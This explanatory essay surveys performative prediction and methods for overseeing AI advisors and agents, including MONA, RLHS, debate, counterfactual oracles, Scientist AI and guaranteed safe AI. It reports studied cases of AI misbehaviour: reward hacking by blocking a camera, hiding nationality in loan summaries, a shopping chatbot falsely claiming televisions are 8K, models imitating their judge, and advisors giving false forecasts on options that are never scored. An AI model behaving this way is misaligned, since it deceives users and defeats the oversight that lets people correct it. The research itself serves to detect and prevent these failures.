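Economists have long worried that public forecasts could undermine themselves. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) traces the question to a 1928 thesis by Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that this makes accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. The modern mathematical theory, performative prediction, dates from 2020.

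Its basic idea is that the data depend on the model in use. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Once people use model θ, the data follow a distribution D(θ). A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly the model does on a data point z. A model can then be the best in two ways.

A model θₛ is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that θₛ itself brings about:

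θₛ minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over θ, with z drawn from D(θₛ)

A model θₒ is performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the data that the other model would bring about:

θₒ minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over θ, with z drawn from D(θ)

Developers often retrain a model on the latest data, which the previous version has influenced. If this process settles down, it settles on a stable model, because retraining no longer changes anything. For well-behaved loss functions, the 2020 theory guarantees that it will settle if

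ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss function curves upward around its lowest point, and β measures how much its slope can change when the data change. If one round of retraining moves the parameters by a distance d, the data move by at most ε × d, and the next round moves the parameters by at most (β/γ) × ε × d. Under the condition, this is less than d, so the changes shrink towards zero.

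Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, with depositors rushing to withdraw their money. Readers react, and the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. The forecast is accurate only if p = 0.1 + 0.8p, which gives p = 0.5. With half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.8, so retraining will converge. If the newspaper starts at 90%, the true probability will be 82%. With enough similar banks to learn from, it will publish 82% next time, then 75.6%, then 70.5%, and so on towards 50%.

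Retraining fails to converge if people react too abruptly to the forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example in which a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the cases, and without it they always occur, so no single forecast can be right. A model retrained on the latest result would predict many cases, then few, and keep alternating. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that including data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a wider range of problems.

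### Self-confirming forecasts can be bad ones

In the bank example, 50% is the only honest forecast, but it gets the worst score. The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy. It takes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0, so lower is better. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The first part is the forecast's inaccuracy. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even with a perfect forecast, and it is highest when q is 50%.

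| Published forecast | True chance of a run | Inaccuracy | Remaining uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.0100 | 0.09 | 0.1000 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2500 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.0100 | 0.09 | 0.1000 |

The newspaper gets its best score by announcing either that a run is certain or that it is impossible. Both forecasts are wrong by 10 percentage points, but they make the outcome easier to predict. They score equally well, even though a run is nine times as likely after the first forecast as after the second.

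Retraining would take the newspaper from any starting point to the worst-scoring forecast, but this result depends on how strongly readers react. Suppose each percentage point in the forecast p moves the true probability by a points, and 50% is still the forecast that comes true. The expected score is then 0.25 + (1 − 2a) × (p − 0.5)². When a is below a half, 50% is both the stable forecast and the best one. When a is between a half and one, retraining still converges to 50%, but that is now the worst forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) identifies the same intermediate range in its own example.

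Perdomo proves a similar result about calibration. Forecasts are calibrated when, for example, events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time. If the forecasts affect only the outcome, and not the information they are based on, a forecaster can always find a calibrated way to predict, however people react. The method has to include some randomness, and it needs no more data than ordinary forecasting.

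A forecaster can be calibrated even in the Covid-19 example, where no forecast can be right, by picking at random between 49.9% and 50.1%. If the forecaster publishes the lower figure, people don't distance and there are many cases, while the higher figure leads to distancing and few cases. Cases are therefore high half the time, so the forecasts of "about 50%" pass the test for calibration. But they don't help anyone predict what will happen, because the outcome depends entirely on which of two nearly identical numbers the forecaster published. Perdomo shows that such calibrated forecasts can still have the worst possible average error.

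An organisation that judges its AI advisor only by calibration could therefore miss the problem. The advisor would look well calibrated, but the records wouldn't show what would have happened after a different forecast.

### Rewarding an advisor for accuracy

Developers could train an AI advisor by rewarding accurate forecasts, usually with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. Under such a rule, forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

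Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that without this assumption the guarantee fails for every strictly proper rule, meaning one under which only the honest report gets the best score. For any such rule, there are situations where exactly one forecast would come true but a false one scores better. If the link between forecast and outcome is smooth and otherwise random, the best-scoring forecast will almost never come true, setting aside forecasts that rule out some outcome completely.

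Some situations have several self-confirming forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank for which the true probability of a run is

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each match the true probability of a run once they are announced. But the best expected Brier score comes from announcing that a run is certain, which raises its true probability to 94.6%. The expected score is then 0.054 (lower is better), compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10%, which would probably leave the bank standing. An advisor built to get the best score would therefore bring down the bank to improve its score, even without any ill will.

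When there are only two possible outcomes, a special scoring rule can keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as anyone likes by penalizing errors at some probabilities vastly more than errors at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy at probabilities near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near a half. Even then, the expert may have a reason to prefer one self-confirming forecast to another. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no proper scoring rule can keep the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth when there are three or more outcomes, and an overseer usually faces many more than three.

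They also simulated 948 random situations with five outcomes, using a rule equivalent to the Brier score. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. If the error fell entirely on two outcomes, each forecast probability would be off by about 7 percentage points. An error that small is tolerable for many decisions, but nobody knows how closely these random situations resemble real ones.

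Another solution is to train the advisor to match the outcomes it sees, without rewarding it for changing them. Retraining does this, and so can a prediction market, where people bet on an outcome, if each trader is too small to affect it. Both lead to forecasts that come true or nearly do, but they don't favour the less harmful ones. At the bank with three self-confirming forecasts, retraining from 55% leads to 10%, while retraining from 65% leads to 90%, so the bank's survival would depend largely on the model's initial forecast.

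### Forecasts about rejected actions

An AI advisor can avoid some of these problems by giving a separate forecast for each action. In the Covid-19 example, it could predict few cases with distancing and many without it. Both predictions are correct whatever the government decides, because the forecast affects the number of cases only through that decision. Separate forecasts are also what overseers most need, since they have to compare the available actions.

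Forecasting the outcome of each possible action creates a new incentive for the advisor. The overseer takes only one action, so nobody finds out whether the forecasts for the others were right. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm that fits the official in the power-cut case. Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of preventing a wider blackout and plan B has a 25% chance. The official will choose whichever plan the advisor rates higher.

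If the advisor reports both figures honestly, the official picks plan A, which has a 50% chance of success, and the advisor's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the advisor instead says 20% for plan A and 25% for plan B, the official picks plan B, which is the worse plan. The advisor's forecast for plan B is correct, so its expected score improves to about 0.19. The false figure for plan A is never scored because plan A is never carried out.

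This resembles agenda control, except that the rejected plan stays on the list. Checking the advisor's past forecasts wouldn't reveal the problem, because every forecast anyone could check was accurate.

The simplest remedy is to reward the advisor for how well things turn out for the overseer, so that their interests match. Boeken and colleagues show how to add a small bonus for accuracy without disturbing this match, as long as the best plan is better than the others by a known margin. But the overseer has to put a value on every outcome in advance. The formula has no value for an outcome nobody thought of, so this remedy works least well when the overseer most needs help.

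Officials could also choose actions at random some of the time, so that every forecast has a chance of being tested, but few could justify occasionally cutting off a hospital for this purpose. Boeken and colleagues propose a third approach, which estimates how much of the error came from the advisor and how much from an unpredictable situation. The advisor then gains nothing by steering people towards actions whose outcomes are easy to predict. This approach requires seeing at least two outcomes of each action taken under the same set of forecasts, which is realistic for a traffic app but not for a war.

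*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) suggests making two or more advisors compete. Each advisor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. An advisor no longer gains by steering the overseer towards a more predictable plan, because that makes prediction easier for its competitors too. If one advisor understates how well a plan would turn out, another can gain by reporting accurately, provided that the overseer acts on the more favourable of the two reports. Hudson proves that, under this decision rule, the overseer always ends up with their preferred plan once the advisors have settled on their best strategies. Small simulations gave similar results, and competitive training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

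The main proof assumes that all the advisors know the true probabilities. Two copies of the same AI model might instead lack the same knowledge. Competition would still remove a reason to mislead, but neither copy could gain by exposing the other's mistake, because neither would know about it.

### An advisor whose answer nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) takes a more drastic approach. An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke worried that a very capable oracle might manipulate its users through its answers, so they designed one that can't gain from doing so.

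Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

1. The overseer asks about something that a computer can check later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle produces an answer, and a random draw decides whether anybody will see it.
3. Usually people do see it. In that case the oracle gets no reward, whatever happens.
4. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone. It waits for the real result and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

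The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so influencing readers cannot increase its reward. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if the answer stays hidden.

An AI trained to predict what would happen if nobody saw its predictions can be wrong once people see them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, the network learned to predict 6, and the company made 7.8 once people saw the prediction. More training wouldn't have closed the gap, because the network had already correctly predicted what the company would make if nobody saw the prediction.

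A warning should often predict what will happen if nobody acts. If an oracle predicts that power will run short at six o'clock unless somebody acts, an official can prevent the shortage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. An advisor rewarded for being right after people have read its warning would instead have an incentive to make predictions that still come true.

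The design is less helpful to an official who wants to know what will happen after they announce a power cut. Households may rush to charge their batteries, and the oracle's answer leaves out reactions to the answer itself. A question about what will follow a particular announcement could include those reactions, but only if officials sometimes make that announcement without seeing the oracle's answer.

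The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if the system hides one answer in a hundred, collecting a thousand examples will take about 100,000 questions. Whenever an answer is hidden, the official has to decide without the forecast. Asking a second oracle instead would defeat the purpose of hiding the answer, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

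Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that can choose only from a short list of answers that people have already judged safe. This limits how much it can manipulate anyone, but its answer can still affect the outcome. If it names the share most likely to rise, people may buy that share and make the answer true.

### Would a real AI advisor do this?

The results on scoring rules are theorems about idealised forecasters that know how their forecasts will affect events and try to get the best score. The accompanying experiments are small simulations. Neither is evidence that a deployed AI advisor has steered an overseer towards a more predictable outcome. The evidence from option prices and the 1987 crash comes from real markets, but it concerns people using formulas rather than AI advisors.

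Today's language models start by learning to predict existing text. Their training rewards accuracy with a proper scoring rule, but their predictions can't change that text, so this part of training gives them no direct reason to influence what they predict.

Hudson describes several ways such behaviour could still arise. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. It might also learn from historical data to aim for accuracy, and later make forecasts that affect events. Both would require a model that pursues accuracy as a goal, which is a stronger assumption than that its training rewarded accuracy.

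Competition between products can favour advisors that recommend predictable plans, even if nobody intends it and the advisors have no goals. Suppose several companies sell advisors to power utilities, and the utilities keep the ones with the best forecasting record. An advisor that happens to favour plans with predictable results will have a better record, so the utilities would be selecting for predictable plans as well as good forecasts.

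Ordinary feedback from forecasts is easier to find than deliberate steering, and often easier to deal with. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that many cases have a simpler solution than the general theory offers. A traffic app can model how drivers will respond to its predictions and include their response in the forecast. A utility could do the same for households that charge their batteries after a warning, if it has records of earlier warnings.

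*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) suggests sorting predictive models by how strongly they can change their surroundings and how serious those changes would be. In the power-cut case, a forecast about water pumps has little effect on the pumps, so the official can judge it by the advisor's record. A public forecast of a shortage could change demand within minutes. To judge that forecast, the official also needs to know what would have happened if the utility had said nothing, and the record can't show that unless the utility has sometimes kept quiet.

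## What if AI predictions inform the feedback that trains AI?

An overseer can use an AI advisor's forecasts to decide whether to approve individual actions, or to give the feedback that trains an AI system. If the forecasts used for training feedback leave out an outcome, the omission affects everything the system does afterwards.

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries something, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. Agents sometimes earn high rewards in ways their designers didn't want, which researchers call reward hacking. When a hack takes several steps, each step can look harmless, so an overseer may watch them all without recognising the hack.

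### Rewarding a step for where it seems to lead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that doesn't rely on the overseer spotting the hack. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation s learns to choose the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + the rewards it can expect later

MONA removes the later rewards and puts a person's judgement in their place:

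rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look useful to the overseer.

In one experiment, an agent on a small grid with two boxes has to push one into a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera's view can push in both boxes and earn the reward twice.

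Suppose the proper route takes 6 moves and the hack takes 15 (these numbers and the approval scores are invented). In ordinary training, the proper route earns a total of 0.94 and the hack earns 1.85, so the agent learns to block the camera. Under MONA, the overseer might give 0.2 for a move towards the hole and nothing for a move towards the camera, because moving towards the camera seems pointless to the overseer. The moves are then worth 0.19 and −0.01. The double score comes later, so it doesn't count towards the move that made it possible.

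*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports public results in which the agent with ordinary training hacked 91.5% of the time and did the task properly 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never hacked and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. Its approval scores were perfect, though, because the researchers calculated them from an agent that already behaved well.

MONA also worked with cruder approval. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its code did better on a separate set of tests, even though the approval did not depend on how much of the task the model's tests covered.

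The drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players until they saw how the game turned out. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear.

### If an AI advisor supplies the approval

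An overseer who can't tell where a step leads may ask an AI advisor. Suppose an agent drafts rules for power cuts, and overseers train it by scoring its plans. The advisor's list of harms again leaves out the phone masts. As in the earlier example, an overseer has a 0.6 chance of foreseeing each harm without the list, and a 0.1 chance of foreseeing the one involving the masts after reading it.

| Invented harm scores | Plan A | Plan B |
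|---|---|---|
| Harm on the advisor's list | 3 | 4 |
| Harm from phone masts failing | 5 | 0 |
| True total | 8 | 4 |
| Average harm counted without the list | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Average harm counted after reading the list | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The overseers without the list miss 40% of the harm, but their average scores still favour plan B, the better plan. The overseers with the list miss less of the harm in plan B and none of the listed harm in plan A, yet they train the agent to prefer plan A. Training averages over many scores, so scattered mistakes largely cancel out, but the agent learns any mistake that nearly all the overseers make. It would keep proposing plans like A even if a later overseer used no advisor.

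But if overseers without the list also thought of the masts only a tenth of the time, they would count 2.3 for plan A and 2.4 for plan B, and would also train the agent towards the worse plan.

Some evidence suggests that AI help can make human feedback worse in this way. In a fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw an AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the cases the AI got wrong. The analysts who followed a coding agent's suggestions deferred to it in much the same way.

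Even an accurate advisor can mislead. Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide whether to approve them from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It summarised the application of a teacher with barely more income than expenses favourably when she was Welsh and doubtfully when she was English.

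They then imagine an overseer who sets the approval by asking a prediction market how well each summary will work. Traders might notice the hidden clue and correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would reward the hack without knowing it. The forecast would be accurate but wouldn't explain the high score, so an overseer in this position should ask the advisor why a step will succeed as well as whether it will.

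Heath replaced the perfect approval in the camera experiment with a learned overseer, made of one model that predicted proper behaviour and another that predicted hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence about safety, because the training was very short and an agent that rarely finishes anything has few chances to cheat. The learned overseer also needed examples of hacking, so somebody had to know about the camera trick beforehand.

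### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that human foresight is a source of bad feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a chatbot's answers and training favours the answers they like. People usually rate an answer straight after reading it. If the answer's value depends on what happens next, they have to predict what will happen, and the answer has just influenced their prediction. Training can therefore reward a chatbot for making people too optimistic.

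Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), shows evaluators a simulated outcome first. In the main experiment it works as follows:

1. A shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot that can see the features of three products.
2. The shopper asks questions, then buys one of the products or none.
3. A language model simulates what happens next. The shopper might find that the television isn't 8K.
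4. An evaluator rates the chatbot's service, knowing this outcome.
5. The ratings train the chatbot.

Language models played the shoppers and evaluators during training. The researchers scored each shopper's decision for its true usefulness, with −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest product that met it. The table gives the results for one small chatbot, Llama-2-7B.

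| When the evaluator rated the chatbot | Rating (−1 to 1) | True usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback earned almost perfect ratings while steering shoppers to products that didn't meet their needs. For example, it learned to claim that televisions were 8K when they weren't.

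The researchers then tested two versions of a similar chatbot with 200 people. Initial ratings were nearly the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the RLHF version and 3.69 for the RLHS version. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the average rating fell to 2.65 for RLHF but was 3.71 for RLHS. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for RLHF and 23% for RLHS.

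This is good evidence that immediate ratings can reward deception when users can't check what they hear. But a shopping requirement is easy to simulate because the designers already knew which fact would matter. A simulator for the power-cut plans would have to include the phone masts. If it left them out, evaluators who saw its detailed simulated future might be even less likely to ask about them than readers of a list.

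Liang and colleagues answer the worry about inaccurate simulators by pointing out that the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper. This removes a reason for the chatbot to deceive the shopper, but the chatbot could still learn to recommend products whose faults the simulator leaves out, which would be another case of error maximisation.

Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS and object to hindsight for a different reason. Feedback based on outcomes encourages an agent to produce good-looking outcomes by any means, including ones nobody understands. In their loan experiment, they tried setting the approval by having a second, fixed model finish the task and then checking its result, and the hidden use of nationality came back. They would rather keep human foresight and deal with flattery in other ways.

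The choice between RLHS and MONA depends on whether the overseer's expectations or the measure of the outcome is easier to manipulate. For a shopping chatbot, the expectations are easier to manipulate, so RLHS seems clearly better. An agent that can block the camera can make the outcome look good whatever it has done, so MONA is safer in that case.

### One AI advisor or two

Another way to improve feedback is to give the overseer two AI advisors that disagree. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer. In most experiments, they assign that system the wrong answer half the time.

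Consultancy resembles the ordinary situation of an overseer with one AI advisor. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in a 2023 experiment with human consultants, judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in 2024 experiments with language models, stronger consultants made judges less accurate because judges agreed with them more often.

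Debate did better in those years, but mostly when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that in 2024 Khan's team found clear gains in this setup, while a broader study led by Kenton found weak gains or none when the judge could see everything.

Later experiments with people have been more encouraging. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about Covid-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% kept their answer.

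An advisor that is wrong half the time is a weak baseline for debate. Based on the published figures, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they reacted the same way to a consultant that was right about 70% of the time, their accuracy would be 70.1%, the same as with debate. Many real advisors should be right more often than that on ordinary questions, so the case for debate is strongest on questions where nobody knows how reliable the advisor is.

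In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges on little-known topics in science and technology. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may come from people who dropped a false belief and then guessed. With weighted votes from several judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

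The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues suggest when to expect a benefit. They had one model propose an answer to a coding or logic problem and another agree or disagree with it, and neither model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. Debate beat consultancy for three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique, without any rebuttals, gave most of the benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but these two conditions make sense, and an organisation could test for both before relying on a critic.

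Debate can also improve training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems using rewards from a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that imitated the judge or the critic. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell.

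With a critic that was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Until the researchers limited the length of its critiques, the critic won nearly every time by writing a lot. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because attacking earned a higher reward.

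### Outcomes that neither side mentions

These experiments measured whether judges chose the right answer, and none counted missing outcomes. A debate can help judges choose correctly without revealing outcomes they overlooked. For example, a debate between two AI advisors over two power-cut plans could help a judge pick the better plan even if neither advisor mentions an outcome the judge has missed.

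| Outcome | Who gains by mentioning it? |
|---|---|
| Dialysis machines stop under plan A only | The advisor for plan B |
| Water pumps fail under plan B only | The advisor for plan A |
| Phone masts fail under both plans | Neither |

An advisor that mentions the phone masts damages its own plan as much as its rival's, so both benefit from keeping quiet. The official could hear an honest and thorough debate and still cut off the ambulance calls. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that simple debate also assumes the two sides really oppose each other, which isn't true here.

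If one advisor argues for approving plan A and the other argues for refusing it, the second gains by naming any serious harm, including harms that plan B shares. A critic that can object to anything is therefore better at finding omissions than an advocate for a rival plan. But it may also raise trivial objections, as the maths critic did, and a word limit that reduces these leaves less room to describe unusual outcomes.

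The critic also has to know that the masts need power. Carro's and Kenton's teams each used the same model on both sides, which makes the contest even but probably leaves the two sides with the same gaps in knowledge. A critic built on a different model, or a person who knows the district, is more likely to know this about the masts.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Some researchers want a consequence model to be the main safeguard on AI agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals and could block an agent's dangerous actions. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the work, launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). Canada and Germany have since promised up to $300 million (PR Newswire headline,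 *LawZero 获加拿大与德国最高 3 亿美元联合资助承诺*).

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design. The training data would separate established facts from claims, so that the system learns that someone wrote "the dam is safe" without learning that the dam is safe. The predictor estimates how likely any statement is to be true, given this evidence. Training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions, which removes the incentive to make self-confirming forecasts.

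A guardrail uses the predictor to decide what to release. The designers first define a harmful event, H. The guardrail then calculates

Δ = logit(chance of H if the answer goes out) − logit(chance of H if it doesn't)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and blocks the answer if Δ reaches a set threshold. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of H from 1% to 2%, Δ is about 0.70, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it. The same test can apply to an agent's proposed actions.

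The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Possible predictors can be grouped by how well they do in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is how many times training could multiply that share. To take an example with invented numbers, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because causing a difficult harm would take many coordinated false reassurances, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards them.

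The theorem addresses a predictor that develops aims of its own. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by missing data, and it doesn't establish that the data contain enough for the predictor to recognise a hazard, so it offers little protection against these ordinary failures. The design is also unfinished, because the 2026 paper sets requirements for separating facts from claims but gives no complete method for doing it.

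The guardrail is also based on the assumption that withholding an answer is safe. In a power shortage, blocking every plan could lead to an uncontrolled blackout. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a separate analysis.

### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes requiring more than a probability from a predictor. Its approach combines a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, which states what must or must not happen, and a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the power cuts, a verifier might prove that no approved plan leaves a hospital without electricity for more than ten minutes.

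The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. Even a flawless proof about hospitals could fail in practice if the model has the wrong wiring for one district.

This remains mostly a research programme. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes world models with formal guarantees as still "challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) gives a more hopeful assessment. It cites systems that learn a model of their environment and can measure how far a simplified version differs from it, but presents agents that learn fully checkable models as a vision for the next generation.

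### Who decides which harms count?

In both proposals, people specify which harms to prevent, and the safeguards cover only those harms. Bengio and colleagues say that people should make this choice, which they call an "important and very difficult normative question" and don't resolve. In guaranteed safe AI, the specification also affects what the world model contains, because the model has to cover only the effects relevant to the specification. If nobody writes a rule about emergency calls, the modellers have no reason to include phone masts, and then nobody can use the model to discover that the rule is missing.

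The proponents have reasonable replies. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that a world model will be incomplete and recommends erring on the side of caution where possible, by allowing for more outcomes than will occur. A cautious model might assume that everything in a district without power stops working, which would cover the masts even if nobody had thought of them, but would also rule out many safe plans.

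Scientist AI's designers can define harm in ordinary language, and the predictor can consider several readings of that definition and block an action that looks dangerous under one of them. This could be an advantage over a list of outcomes. If H is "a dialysis patient dies", the masts make no difference. If H is "someone dies because of the power cut", a good predictor could connect the masts to the ambulance calls by itself, so the people who write H would have to name only the harm and not every route to it.

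Bengio and colleagues add that H, the definition of harm, doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the predictor never learns to pursue or avoid it. That is fair for the predictor, but an agent that keeps revising its plan until the guardrail accepts it is in effect searching for harms that the definition leaves out. They recognise that a definition that could withstand such a search would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends surrounding the predictor with other, partly independent controls, which would help most if their designers don't start from the same definition of harm.

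A written definition does have one advantage over a human rater's judgement, in that outsiders can read it. A dialysis patient or a telephone engineer can point out what H leaves out, if someone shows it to them before the guardrail goes into use.

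## Is an independent human forecast worth having if the AI's is better?

If an AI advisor predicts outcomes better than its overseer does, an overseer who departs from its forecast will usually end up further from the truth. An official's hunch that a power cut is more dangerous than the advisor estimates may be right once, but acting on every such hunch would do more harm than ignoring them all. This is a reason to doubt that overseers should keep making their own forecasts, as much of the worry about AI advisors assumes. Human forecasts are also expensive, and a utility could spend the money on backup batteries instead. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that using a team of superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

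### How good are AI forecasters?

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional human forecasters answer the same questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score of a team of the best bots against the professionals, where zero would mean they did equally well.

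| Round | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the latest round could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from its own benchmark. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for an ordinary human forecast and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. The score is 100 minus a forecaster's typical error in percentage points (the square root of the Brier score),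 so answering 50% to every question scores 50.

This comparison is weaker than the Metaculus one because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems have since answered different questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where access to data helps more than judgement. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial reason to object, but the institute concedes that its comparison gets less reliable with time. Some of the other questions come from prediction markets, and entrants receive the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 entrants scored worse than the price they were given and that none reliably beat it. A high score on those questions may therefore come in large part from staying close to the market price.

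Even so, the best AI systems are now about as good as the best people at ordinary forecasting questions, and most overseers are not superforecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) concluded that language models had come close to the best human forecasters, a year after writing that they couldn't compete. He now works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but when he wrote, bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer contest.

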